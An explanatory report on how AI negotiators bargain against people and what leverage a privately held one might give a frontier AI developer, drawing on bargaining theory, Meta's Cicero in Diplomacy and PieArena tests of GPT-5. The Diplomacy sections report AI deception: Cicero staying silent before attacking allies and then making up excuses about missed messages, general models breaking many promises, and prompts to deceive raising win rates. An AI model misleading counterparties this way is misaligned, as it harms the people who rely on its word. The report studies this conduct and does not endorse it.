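# AI negotiators against humans: how well they bargain and how much leverage a privately held one would give

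## What bargaining skill can change in a deal

An AI negotiator is a computer system that bargains over prices or contract terms for someone, or coaches the person who does the bargaining. Recent ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some are already in commercial use. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions chatbots that Walmart uses to negotiate prices and terms with its suppliers, and a bot called Nibble that haggles with customers of the online retailer ASOS.

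A privately held negotiator is an AI system that one party can use to bargain while its counterparties (the people or organisations on the other side of the deal) have nothing comparable. The obvious candidate to own one is a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable models and can use a model in its own dealings before selling access to anyone else. Such a company bargains with investors, governments, commercial partners and its own board, often over sums so large that a few percentage points matter. How much it could gain depends first on how much of a deal skill can change, and economists have a fairly exact way of working that out.

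### The parts of a deal

A party's walk-away alternative, or BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), is the best it can get if the talks fail. For someone selling a house, it might be a firm offer of $400,000 from a second buyer.

A party's alternative sets its reservation price, the worst price it would accept before walking away. Given the second offer, the seller should refuse anything below $400,000, adjusted slightly if the second buyer is slow to pay or hard to deal with. If the first buyer would pay up to $450,000, any price between the two figures leaves both of them better off than no deal. Those prices make up the bargaining range, or "zone of possible agreement" (ZOPA). If the first buyer's limit were $390,000, there would be no range, and even a brilliant negotiator could only save both sides time by recognizing this early.

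The surplus is the value that a deal creates above both sides' walk-away alternatives, which for the house is $50,000. At a price of $420,000 the buyer gets $30,000 of it and the seller $20,000, so the buyer's share of the surplus is 60%. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark that sets language models to negotiate business-school cases, write this in general form. Let u_i be what an agreement is worth to party i, and b_i what its walk-away alternative is worth. Then:

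surplus of party i: s_i = u_i − b_i

share of party i: p_i = s_i / (s_1 + s_2)

Both quantities are measured from the alternative, not from zero. The house seller who collects $420,000 has gained only $20,000 from the negotiation, because $400,000 was already available.

When price is the only issue, each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. With several issues, the two sides can increase the total surplus by trading concessions on things they value differently, which is called value creation. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) gives a simple example in which Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Jack's pen is worth 10 units to Bill and 1 to Jack; Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. In the bargain Nash works out, Bill gives up the book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives the pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. In a modern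 example from Zhu and colleagues, an inventor licenses a product that still needs a regulator's approval to a firm. The inventor is optimistic about approval and the firm is not, so a bonus payable only on approval is worth more to the inventor than the firm expects it to cost. Both can therefore prefer a contract with a big bonus and a small upfront fee.

Leverage is everything that lets a party obtain better terms: its alternatives, information, patience, legal powers and skill. Bargaining skill is only the part of leverage that comes from how the talks are conducted, with the alternatives and the facts held fixed. An AI system that finds its owner a second bidder adds to the owner's leverage without showing bargaining skill in this sense.

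### How the surplus gets divided

Logic alone does not settle the price within the range both sides would accept. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains that at any price in that range, at least one side would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and if both know each other's limits, the other side knows this too. Each side concedes only when it expects the other not to.

Nash avoided this problem by asking what two rational people could expect if they knew each other's preferences and were "equal in bargaining skill". He required that they not settle on a deal when another would make both better off, that removing options they would not have chosen not change the result, and that they gain equally if their positions are symmetric. Since the units for measuring each person's satisfaction are arbitrary, only one rule meets these conditions, which is to pick the agreement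 with the largest product of the two surpluses, (u_1 − b_1) × (u_2 − b_2). When the parties can pay each other in money, this gives each the same money profit. If Bill and Jack's units were dollars, Bill would keep the ball, which he values more, and pay Jack $5. Their total gain would rise from $17 to $18, and each would get $9.

Equal skill is exactly the assumption that a privately held negotiator would break. The usual repair, which the economists Anbarci and Sun credit to Harsanyi and Selten in 1972, is the asymmetric Nash solution. It puts a weight *a*, between 0 and 1, on party 1's side, and the parties choose the agreement that maximises

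(u_1 − b_1)^a × (u_2 − b_2)^(1−a)

When money can move freely between the parties, *a* is party 1's share of the surplus, so a weight of 0.6 gives party 1 60%. If the total surplus is S and party 1 gets s, then after taking logarithms the task is to maximise a·log(s) + (1−a)·log(S − s). The maximum is where a/s = (1−a)/(S − s), which gives s = aS.

The weight describes a lopsided split but doesn't explain it. One explanation is that one party is more patient than the other. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1, where delay hurts both. Whoever makes an offer has to give the other side only as much as it would gain by refusing and making its own offer in the next round, allowing for the delay. Suppose a dollar next round is worth d_1 of a dollar today to party 1, and d_2 to party 2. If party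 1 keeps x when it proposes and party 2 keeps y when it proposes, then 1 − x = d_2·y and 1 − y = d_1·x. Solving these equations gives x = (1 − d_2)/(1 − d_1·d_2).

As the time between offers shrinks, who goes first stops mattering, and party 1's share approaches r_2/(r_1 + r_2), where r_1 and r_2 are the rates at which waiting erodes the deal's value to each side. If the deal loses 5% of its value a year for the buyer and 10% for the seller, the buyer gets 10/15, or two thirds. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) sum this up in their survey of these models, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*: "It always pays to be more patient". Rubinstein's result is more extreme when each round costs each side a fixed sum, because the side with the lower cost then gets the whole surplus if it makes the first offer, however small the difference in costs.

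Software can keep negotiating cheaply for as long as it takes, but this mostly doesn't make its owner more patient. The rates in the formula measure how much delay hurts the owner, and a start-up with four months of cash left needs a quick deal whether a person or software negotiates for it. This report therefore treats patience as leverage rather than skill, even though both affect the weight *a*. Patience also matters less when something other than delay pushes the parties to agree. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a model driven by impatience with one driven by the risk that talks collapse. If that risk dominates, the weights move back towards equality.

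People in laboratory experiments do not follow these formulas closely. Fu and colleagues review several decades of experiments with alternating offers, in which whoever moves first has a clear advantage and the pattern of rejected offers suggests that bargainers care about fairness as well as money. The theory predicts fairly well whether a change will raise or lower the price, but it is poor at predicting exactly how much.

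Real bargaining ranges can be wide enough for skill to matter. *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage* (Grennan, 2014) provides the best evidence of this. Grennan studied what 96 US hospitals paid for coronary stents (small metal tubes that hold heart arteries open) between 2004 and 2007. Different hospitals paid the same supplier different prices for the same stent. Using a model of demand and bargaining, Grennan estimated how much of the variation came from costs, competition and doctors' preferences, and how much came from where in the range each hospital and supplier settled. The second part, which Grennan calls bargaining ability, accounted for 79% of the variation in price.

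The 79% is a share of the price differences between hospitals, not of the price itself. In the model, "ability" means anything that moves a price within its range, so it can include patience and internal organisation as well as good talking. Still, much of this ability stayed with particular firms, and its pattern over time suggested that firms learn. Bargaining ability may matter less in other markets. *Negotiation as a Learning Process* describes the opposite view, drawn from wage bargaining, that ordinary market variables often explain most of the differences between settlements and leave very little for negotiators to influence.

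### A worked example

Suppose a company will sell a division for $800m or more, and a buyer will pay up to $1,000m. The surplus is $200m, and an even split puts the price at $900m.

If a better negotiator raised the buyer's share of the surplus to 60%, the buyer would keep $120m and pay $880m. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged about 60% against business students in a price-only test by Zhu and colleagues. If the buyer's skill stayed the same but a rival division came on the market, and buying that instead would leave the buyer $100m better off, the buyer should pay no more than $900m for the first division. The range would then shrink to $800m–$900m, and an even split would give a price of $850m.

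| Case | Bargaining range | Buyer's share | Price | Saving against $900m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | $800m–$1,000m | 50% | $900m | none |
| Better negotiator | $800m–$1,000m | 60% | $880m | $20m |
| New alternative | $800m–$900m | 50% | $850m | $50m |
| Both | $800m–$900m | 60% | $840m | $60m |

Bargaining skill changes where the two sides settle within the range of terms both would accept, and that range depends on their alternatives to a deal. Extra skill is worth the change in share multiplied by the surplus, so gaining ten percentage points brings $20m when the surplus is $200m and $10m when it is $100m.

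The range also limits how much a buyer or seller can gain. Even a perfectly skilled buyer would pay $800m, because the seller would do better to walk away than accept less. The gain can exceed this limit only if someone misjudges what the deal or an alternative is worth. For example, a seller who wrongly believes that nobody else wants the division might sell it for $750m. Bluffing about one's own limit matters less, because it shifts the price within the true range. However, *Lying in negotiations* argues that every formal rule for dividing a surplus is as vulnerable as possible to a party that lies about its preferences.

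The $850m in the table may not hold. At the original price of $900m the buyer already gains $100m, as much as the rival division would bring, so a threat to leave is not credible. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, argue that an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would take it, and this prediction did well against the conventional one in their experiment. If they are right, the price stays at $900m, and an alternative worth $140m to the buyer would lower it only to $860m.

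The conventional calculation fits better when a party enjoys its alternative during the talks. A tenant who keeps renting cheaply while negotiating to buy the building, for example, is comfortable with deadlock. The survey by Binmore and colleagues notes that other theorists reached very different conclusions about outside options, so the safest reading is that this new alternative saves the buyer between nothing and $50m, and bargaining skill could be worth more than the alternative.

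In the economist Rasmusen's model, tougher bargaining wins a larger share but raises the risk of no deal, so the side with more to lose from a breakdown has less reason to be tough. In the example, the buyer who goes from $100m to $120m of surplus is worse off on average if the tougher style prevents more than one in six deals that would otherwise have closed.

Value creation carries less of this risk. Suppose the negotiators discover that a later closing date would save the seller $50m in tax and cost the buyer $10m. The surplus grows to $240m, and an even split gives each side $120m. The buyer gains $20m, the same as it would from getting 60% of the original surplus. The seller also gains $20m, so it has no reason to resist.

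### Agent or adviser

An AI negotiator can act as an agent, exchanging messages directly with the counterparty as Walmart's chatbot does, or as an adviser, talking only to its owner, who bargains in person. Fu and colleagues make much the same distinction between AI as a decision aid and AI as an autonomous bargaining counterpart.

The counterparty can test an AI agent that negotiates directly, save its messages and look for weaknesses. It may not know about an AI that only advises a human negotiator. Such an adviser can spend days before a meeting estimating the other side's reservation price or assembling packages of terms, but it can affect the deal only through the negotiator, who may misunderstand or ignore its advice, or be unable to consult it while the other side waits for an answer.

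An AI agent is better suited than an AI adviser to one tactic, which is showing the other side that it cannot concede. Schelling doubted that cleverness is always an advantage in bargaining, because a sophisticated negotiator has trouble seeming as obstinate as a truly obstinate one. A negotiator who visibly cannot concede often wins. In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer whose directors have authorized their agent to pay no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this and has not already made a similar commitment, the seller takes the $16,000. An AI agent might get the same result with locked instructions that the other side could verify, but it would also run the same risk of losing the deal if its fixed position were beyond what the other side could accept. An adviser cannot bind anyone in this way, because the person it advises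 remains free to give in.

People usually do the speaking in talks with investors or ministers, so a frontier developer would more likely use an AI as an adviser than as a direct negotiator in its most valuable deals. Zhu and colleagues tested students who typed to an AI agent. The share an agent wins that way carries over to an adviser only to the extent that the person at the table can use the advice.

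## What Cicero's Diplomacy results measure

Cicero is an AI system that Meta's researchers built to play Diplomacy, a board game that depends largely on private conversation. In 2022 it became the first AI to match people at the full game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) quotes the Washington Post calling Cicero "adept at negotiation and trickery" and tests whether that description is accurate. Cicero's human opponents had no such system, so they were in roughly the position of someone facing a privately held AI negotiator.

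### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each control one of the European powers just before the First World War. The map has 34 regions called supply centers, and a player who captures 18 of them wins outright. Each turn starts with private one-to-one talks. Then all the players submit their orders at the same time, so nobody learns what the others have really done until it is too late to respond.

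Talk matters in Diplomacy because a player whom nobody helps tends to get stuck. Two units of equal strength block each other, and an attacker gets through only with more support than the defender has. That support can come from another player. For example, an English fleet in Norway can support a German fleet moving into Sweden. But no rule enforces a promise of help, so England can agree to support the move and then attack Germany instead.

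The supplement to Meta's paper (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*) gives the scoring rules for the league where Cicero played. Games stopped after eight game-years. Unless someone had won outright, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of its number of supply centers. If five survivors held 10, 8, 8, 4 and 4 centers, the leader got 100/260, or 38%. The shares always add to 100%, so seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

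### How Cicero worked

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero as having two main parts, a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages to fit them. Cicero updated its plans every time it sent or received a message.

Cicero first predicted what every other player would do, starting from a guess that a model trained on human games made from the board and the conversation so far. Guesses like this are easy to manipulate. In one position, such a model gave a 94% chance that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had never agreed to do, and the model gave Belgium an 85% chance. People mostly send such thanks after a real agreement, and the model had learned that the thanks and the move go together without learning that the agreement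 causes both.

The planner corrected for this by assuming that players also want to do well. It looked for the policy π_i (a probability for each set of orders that player i might submit) that maximises

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is player i's expected score given the other players' policies, π_−i. The starting policy, predicted from human play, is τ_i, and D_KL measures how far player i's policy diverges from it. The parameter λ sets the weight on staying close to human play, relative to expected score. To find the policy, the planner repeatedly set the probability of each option *a* in proportion to τ_i(a) · exp(Q_i(a)/λ), where Q_i(a) is the option's expected score. Suppose people in some position choose a safe move 80% of the time and a bold one 20% of the time, and the bold move's expected score is 2λ higher. The odds of the bold move rise from 0.25 to 0.25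 × e², or about 1.85, which is a probability of 65%.

Cicero then chose its best reply to these predictions, with a weaker bias towards typical human play. The researchers kept this bias because an earlier program that learned only by playing against itself did not share people's conventions and so did poorly in games with several of them, although it was superhuman in two-player versions.

Cicero then chose the "intents" for a message, which were a move for itself and a move for the recipient. Its own was the move it currently planned to make. For the recipient, it chose the move that was best for Cicero among those the recipient seemed likely to make or would benefit from. A good offer is similar in that it asks for as much as the other side will still accept.

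The language model turned the intents into messages. It had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and had learned from nearly 13 million messages in 40,408 human games. The researchers had used software to label those messages with the moves they implied, so that planned moves could guide the wording during play. For example, a plan to enter Bulgaria with an ally's help might produce "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

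Finally, filters threw out bad drafts. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense, and together they rejected 53% of drafts in live games. Another filter removed messages that contradicted the intents. A third estimated how each draft would change everyone's moves and blocked any that would make Cicero's plan less valuable, such as a message warning a neighbor of a coming attack.

### The 2022 league results

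Between August and October 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online blitz league, with five minutes of talks per turn. It sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

Cicero's average score of 25.8% was 1.8 times the 14.3% that equal players would get. Calling it "more than double the human average" makes the result sound more impressive than it should, because the six people in each game shared whatever Cicero left, which brought their average down to (100 − 25.8)/6, or 12.4%. The opponents' results also varied widely. Brown and colleagues list 14 people who averaged zero, 13 of whom played only once, and one who averaged 35% over 11 games.

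The players did not know they were facing a machine. Usernames were hidden during games, and although the website stated in general terms that it took part in AI research, Meta told nobody which games included Cicero until the experiment was over. No in-game message showed that a player believed they were playing an AI, and Bakhtin and colleagues report only one suspicion, raised in a chat after a game. They think the five-minute time limit helped Cicero pass as human, because people in a hurry make mistakes similar to Cicero's, which sometimes contradicted its own plans.

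Meta kept Cicero's identity secret because, in earlier tests of a version without talk, some players had tried to work out which power was the bot so they could attack it. Cicero therefore scored its 25.8% against opponents who had no reason to guard against a bot.

Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran 24 games in which the players knew from the start that a bot was present. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if everyone had played equally well. The results by country are better evidence of how well it played. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centers when it played Austria, compared with 1.0 for people. The gap was much smaller for Italy, where Cicero averaged 4.1 and people averaged 3.9.

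The researchers also asked players to guess which opponents were bots. By the end of a game, the guesses had an average F-score of 0.81, which combines the share of bots a player caught with the share of the player's accusations that were right. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know to look for it, but this may be too strong. Bots held about two thirds of the seats a player was guessing about, so if the score is calculated in the usual way, a player who accused everyone would have scored about 0.8.

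### How much came from talk

Neither team ran the most direct test, which would be to enter a version of Cicero that sends no messages in the same league against people. The evidence they collected suggests that Cicero's results came mainly from tactics.

In 180 games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let three of the seven players send messages and silenced the other four. Some of the players who could send messages sent ordinary ones, some could only discuss moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best type of message gained players 0.2 more supply centers than random messages did, and the true effect could easily be zero. By comparison, starting as France instead of Russia gained them 2.8 more supply centers.

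Brown and colleagues' simulations complicate this. Cicero scored 32.0% against six copies of a simpler agent that imitated human play, but only 13.7% when it could not send messages. The messages' content hardly mattered. Cicero did at least as well without the intents or the nonsense filters, and sending about four times as many messages raised its score to 50.4%. The imitators had learned that friendly chatter goes with friendly behavior, which made them easy to exploit. Against six copies of Cicero, a version that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5%, compared with the 14.3% an equal player would get. The value of messages depends heavily on the opponent, and neither kind of opponent closely resembles a person.

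The league games give some evidence of how talking affected Cicero's play. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero gave with those it would have given before each round of talks. Talking raised the number of support moves that Cicero and another player successfully coordinated from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for its human opponents.

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before the talks began and logged Cicero's plans at the same point. They counted persuasion as successful when a player made an unplanned move that another player had suggested. They also used software to read the messages and flag broken commitments, in which a player agreed to a move and then did something else.

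| Sender and recipient | Share of persuasion attempts that worked | Share of messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at changing a human player's mind. Cicero sent nearly twice as many messages per seat, which would partly offset this. But only about 8% of messages were attempts at persuasion, so fewer than 1% of Cicero's messages to people changed a move.

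The same research group then turned Cicero into an adviser. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) describes 12 games in which 41 players received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither, chosen at random each turn. Novices accepted 33% of the suggested moves but only 6% of the messages, while experienced players accepted 6% of the moves and 3% of the messages. Some novices used the suggested moves to write their own messages to other players. Players did best with both kinds of advice, but those who got only messages did slightly worse than the model's baseline. With help, people who barely knew the rules could compete with veterans. The sample and the effects per turn were small, but the study is useful evidence about AI advisers because people gained from the advice while ignoring most of it.

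### The dispute over deception

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with. Cross (2026) presents the critics' view in *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, an article on a small AI news site. Cross writes that Meta intended Cicero to "never intentionally backstab" its allies, but that Cicero made promises it never intended to keep and broke alliances when that was most useful. Cross concludes that designing a system to be honest does not keep it honest under pressure to win.

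Cicero's design supports Meta's account of promises about the current turn. Cicero based those messages on the move it was planning at the time, and it broke promises mostly because its plan changed later. It also made some plain errors, since the filter for messages that contradicted its plan caught only about 65% of them in a test.

For promises about future turns, however, Cicero saved time by taking its intents from a model of what people usually say, without any planning. When it told an ally what it would do next year, it had no plan to keep or break. The phrase "never intended to keep" is fair in one sense, but it suggests a scheme to deceive, which Cicero did not have.

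Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) what happened when Cicero planned to attack an ally. The language model drafted messages that were honest about the plan, the value filter rejected all of them, and the ally heard nothing. If the two were still working together afterwards, Cicero would often open the next round by apologising that it hadn't seen the ally's message in time. This was false, an excuse the language model had learned from human games, and players often forgave the move as an honest mistake, at least the first time.

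The filters checked messages against Cicero's planned moves, so they could miss an invented excuse about the past. Cicero was more honest about its next move than most Diplomacy players are, but it also misled people by staying silent and making up excuses.

The broken commitments in the table fit the first half of that, since people broke their word to Cicero and to each other more often than Cicero did. But only about half of the cases the detector flagged were real, and it could not recognise a broken alliance unless someone had named a specific move. It would also have missed the silences and the excuses.

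People trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other, despite its honesty. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also reported lying to it more often, with 273 deliberate lies to Cicero (roughly 5% of the messages they sent it) and 45 to each other (roughly 2%).

### General language models at the board

Cicero needed special training on Diplomacy, but the software presented in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) lets ordinary language models play the full game without it. The software describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher. All the models were from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models play.

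One result suggests that talking can reduce a strong player's advantage. OpenAI's o3 beat the Chinese model Kimi K2 by 3.1 points on the study's scoring scale when players could not talk. When they could, it led by only 0.65 points, a difference well within chance. The other players rated their relations with o3 as unusually warm for a power of its size. Duffy and colleagues suggest that these good relations made o3 less likely to take territory from friendly powers.

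These models were much less reliable partners than Cicero seems to have been. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to track the promises of four models, and it classified between 35% and 51% of those promises as broken. The rate was 60–78% for promises to support another player or join an attack. These are shares of promises, so they can't be compared directly with Wongkamjan and colleagues' shares of messages. Repeated runs of the GPT-4o judge also agreed only moderately.

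No people took part in those games or in the ones in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which put Claude Opus 4.6 in all seven seats of a variant set in ancient China. A language model also plays each country in *AI Diplomacy*, a project by the media company Every. Cicero's games are still the main evidence on how well an AI plays full Diplomacy against people.

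*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested people against newer models in a simpler game of alliances. In this version of the conquest game Risk, four players with secret goals can make private, non-binding deals. In 82 games, each with one person against three AI players, the people won 41.5%, where equal players would each win 25%. A mixed group of models won 22.0% from the same starting positions against other AI players, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%, about as often as the people. The people were 40 students and staff from one university, with no special training in the game.

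Talk mattered more here than in Diplomacy, perhaps because O'Neill and colleagues had deliberately made the tactics easier. When they barred one AI player from negotiating while the others carried on, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. The models were soft negotiators. They closed a deal in 94% of their talks and promised to send troops to help the other side about six times as often per deal as people did. This default manner evidently hurt their results, since a few lines of instructions telling them to bargain harder raised their win rate to 30.9%, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%.

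### From the board to a deal

Meta hoped that technology like Cicero's would one day negotiate on people's behalf, but Cicero's Diplomacy score does not measure how much people would gain from that. The score counts everything a player holds, not the player's share of the surplus that agreements create. Much of Cicero's margin came from good moves, and a player with a stronger position on the board has less need of any particular ally. In a business deal, needing the other side less would be a form of leverage rather than bargaining skill.

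Diplomacy also gives a planner unusually good information, because every player can see all the units and knows that the others want the same supply centers. Cicero could practise against itself because the rules determine who wins. A company buying another doesn't know the seller's reservation price, and finding it out is a large part of the job. A buyer's negotiator would need skills that Cicero mostly lacked. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it had little ability to ask questions strategically, choose when to reveal information or explain its actions, and that it did not consider how a message might affect a relationship over time.

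Diplomacy is also zero-sum, so two allies can both gain only at another player's expense. Cicero's results therefore don't show whether it could create value for both sides of a deal without taking it from someone else.

Diplomacy has no contracts or courts to enforce promises, so a player has to judge whether an ally will keep one. In a large deal, lawyers write the promises down and the buyer's accountants check the seller's claims before anyone signs (due diligence), so judging the other side's honesty matters less and careful drafting matters more. Cicero's usual excuse, an apology for a missed message, would also be less useful. It can work on a stranger with five minutes to think, but a company's counterparties have weeks, keep records and may talk to each other.

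Diplomacy is a better model of the period before anyone signs anything. For example, a start-up seeking money from several investors has to guess how each will react to what the others do, and most of what they tell it isn't binding. Software that predicted each investor's next step from the conversations so far could help the founder decide whom to call first. The software would need a decent estimate of what each investor wants, which Cicero had from the rules of the game.

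## Testing an AI negotiator against people

Cicero's score in Diplomacy reflected both bargaining and tactics. A cleaner test of bargaining gives a person and an AI system an invented deal, fixes in advance what every outcome is worth to each side, and measures how they divide the surplus. PieArena, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, includes the most direct tests of this kind so far. Against business students, OpenAI's GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus when haggling over the price of a property and 46.2% when negotiating a job offer with seven issues. The second result is too close to half to show that either side was better.

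### What a sound test needs

To test an AI negotiator against people, researchers have to assign the payoffs and tell each side only its own. An outsider who sees a house sell for $420,000 can't tell who did well without knowing the most the buyer would have paid and the least the seller would have accepted. If the two sides can see each other's limits, the test doesn't measure how well they discover them.

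People and the AI should also take turns in both roles, because few cases are symmetric. Suppose one role is worth r percentage points more than an even split when the players are equally good, and the AI's extra skill is worth s points. The AI gets 50 + r + s in the better role and 50 − r + s in the worse one. The average is 50 + s, so the effect of the role cancels out. If the AI plays only the better role, researchers can measure only r + s, and running more sessions won't show how much of it is skill.

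Having pairs of people play the same case would solve this problem too, because the person in the better role should average 50 + r. This baseline would also show how much surplus people create together and how often they fail to agree.

A test has to count failed deals as zero. A negotiator that takes 65% of the surplus when it closes a deal, but closes only 75% of its deals, averages 49% of the available surplus. That is slightly less than the 50% it would get by closing every deal with an even split.

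The people also need a reason to try, so ideally their pay rises with the value of their own result. Someone who gains nothing from a better price may concede just to finish.

All this makes tests with people slow and expensive, so many researchers put AI systems on both sides instead. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, gives another reason: without people, any difference in outcomes comes from the models and not from how people adapt to them. That makes sense for comparing models, but a test of what an AI would win from people has to include how they adapt.

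### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu and colleagues recruited students at the end of a negotiation course at an elite US business school. Each student read private instructions and then exchanged typed messages with GPT-5 for up to six rounds. Software calculated the result from the final terms. If there was no deal, each side got only its walk-away alternative.

In the price case, GPT-5 always played a buyer who wanted a small property to complete a larger site, and the student always played the seller. The surplus was $200,000. In the hiring case, a recruiter and a candidate for a senior marketing job negotiated the salary, signing bonus, start date, location, remote work, vacation and a special assignment. Outcomes were scored in points instead of money, and the two sides had different priorities, which left room for value creation.

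| | Price case | Hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Student's role | Always seller | Recruiter or candidate |
| Valid sessions | 89 | 55 |
| Sessions that ended in a deal | 82 | 51 |
| Deals in the main analysis | 68 | 40 |
| GPT-5's share of the surplus | 60.3% | 46.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 55.8–64.5% | 37.1–55.5% |

The main analysis uses fewer deals because the researchers drew a random subset in which each side spoke first equally often. They also balanced the students' roles in the hiring case and the sessions in which GPT-5 had scaffolding in the price case. Scaffolding is extra software that makes a model track the state of the talks and plan before it replies.

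Excluding the seven sessions that failed, GPT-5 averaged a surplus of $120,551 on the property and the students averaged $79,449. If the failures count as zero, GPT-5 averaged about $111,000, or 55.5% of the available surplus, the students averaged about $73,000, and the rest was lost. A buyer who split every deal evenly and never failed would have made $100,000. Nobody ran this case with two people, so there is no way to tell whether an 8% failure rate is high or low for it.

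The hiring result is much less precise, with a confidence interval running from a clear loss for GPT-5 to a modest win. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the data are about three times as likely if the two sides are equally good as if one has a systematic advantage, but they claim only to have found no evidence of a medium or larger difference.

The price and hiring cases differ in too many ways besides complexity to conclude that GPT-5 is good at haggling but only average at complex deals. Instructors taught the students how to handle multi-issue cases immediately before the hiring assignment. The students also did that assignment on their own time, when they could have asked another chatbot for help, whereas they did the price case in class. Still, GPT-5 showed no advantage in the hiring case, which more closely resembles deals with investors and partners because those usually have many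 issues.

### How much of the 60% is skill

GPT-5 always bought and the students always sold, so the price test measures role and skill together. Zhu and colleagues estimated the effect of role separately in a similar case, where AI models played a homeowner and a contractor haggling over an emergency job. When the two models were equally skilled, one side got about 61% of the surplus because of its role.

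The figures in that case are different, so the 61% doesn't apply to the property sale, where the roles might have favored either side. But the advantage it reflects is as large as GPT-5's whole lead over the students. GPT-5's skill added about five points if human buyers would have averaged 55% in the property case, and about fifteen if they would have averaged 45%.

GPT-5 also bargained well in the emergency-job case, where every model played both roles. It averaged 63.1% without scaffolding, the best of 13 models, so its lead over the students probably didn't come entirely from being the buyer.

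The students' incentives may have inflated the lead. They received participation credit and individual feedback, and had to write about their strategy and performance. The only money was a $200 lottery prize for completed deals, which rewarded students for closing at any price. Zhu and colleagues cite a review of 74 experiments in which the size of performance-based payments made no substantial difference to average bargaining behavior. This evidence addresses the concern about low stakes better than the concern that the prize rewarded agreement.

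The invitation told the students they would be negotiating with a chatbot, so unlike Cicero's opponents, they knew they were facing an AI when GPT-5 won its 60%. People may bargain differently with a machine than with a person, so the same messages could have won more or less under a human name.

Six rounds of typed chat is also a narrow kind of negotiation. GPT-5 could write a polished argument in seconds while a student was still thinking. Large deals take longer, which would help people catch up but also give an AI more material to analyze, and the test can't show which effect would matter more.

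Zhu and colleagues argue that their students are a fair stand-in for professionals. They cite a 2011 study by Herbst and Schwarz, who found that students with some training did better than untrained ones and that professional negotiators did not significantly outperform the trained students. That result doesn't prove the two groups are equally good, and it comes from an exercise that gives everyone the same briefing. An investment banker's advantage over a student probably lies mostly in knowing the industry, the usual terms and the people, which is little help in a simulated sale of a fictional building.

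### Surplus created by pairs of the same kind

Students provided a human baseline in only one case, another job negotiation, for a short-term consultant. Zhu and colleagues paired students with students and each model with a copy of itself, then compared the surplus each pair created with the maximum possible. The 23 student pairs averaged 0.874 of the maximum. GPT-5 pairs averaged 0.960, a significant difference. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also beat the students, while Claude Opus 4.5 and several others did significantly worse.

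GPT-5 pairs thus left about a third as much value unclaimed as student pairs did. This is encouraging for value creation, but finding a good trade depends on both negotiators, and here both were GPT-5. One copy is likely to describe its priorities in a way the other understands, whereas a human partner might be vaguer or refuse to reveal anything. The result also doesn't show who would get the extra value.

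In a scaffolded version of the same case, one module summarizes the offers so far before each message and estimates what the other side wants and can't accept. A second module then sets a goal for the round and drafts a package to offer. The other side doesn't see either module's output. Of 12 models, three created significantly more surplus with the first module alone, and six did with both.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that scaffolding puts a floor under weak models and adds little to strong ones. But their averages cover only the runs that ended in a verified agreement. Counting the other runs as zero changes the picture:

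| Model | Completed deals out of 20 (without → with scaffolding) | Average in completed deals | Average over all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 → 19 | 0.960 → 0.970 | 0.91 → 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 → 20 | 0.800 → 0.903 | 0.76 → 0.90 |
| Grok 3 | 19 → 15 | 0.854 → 0.962 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
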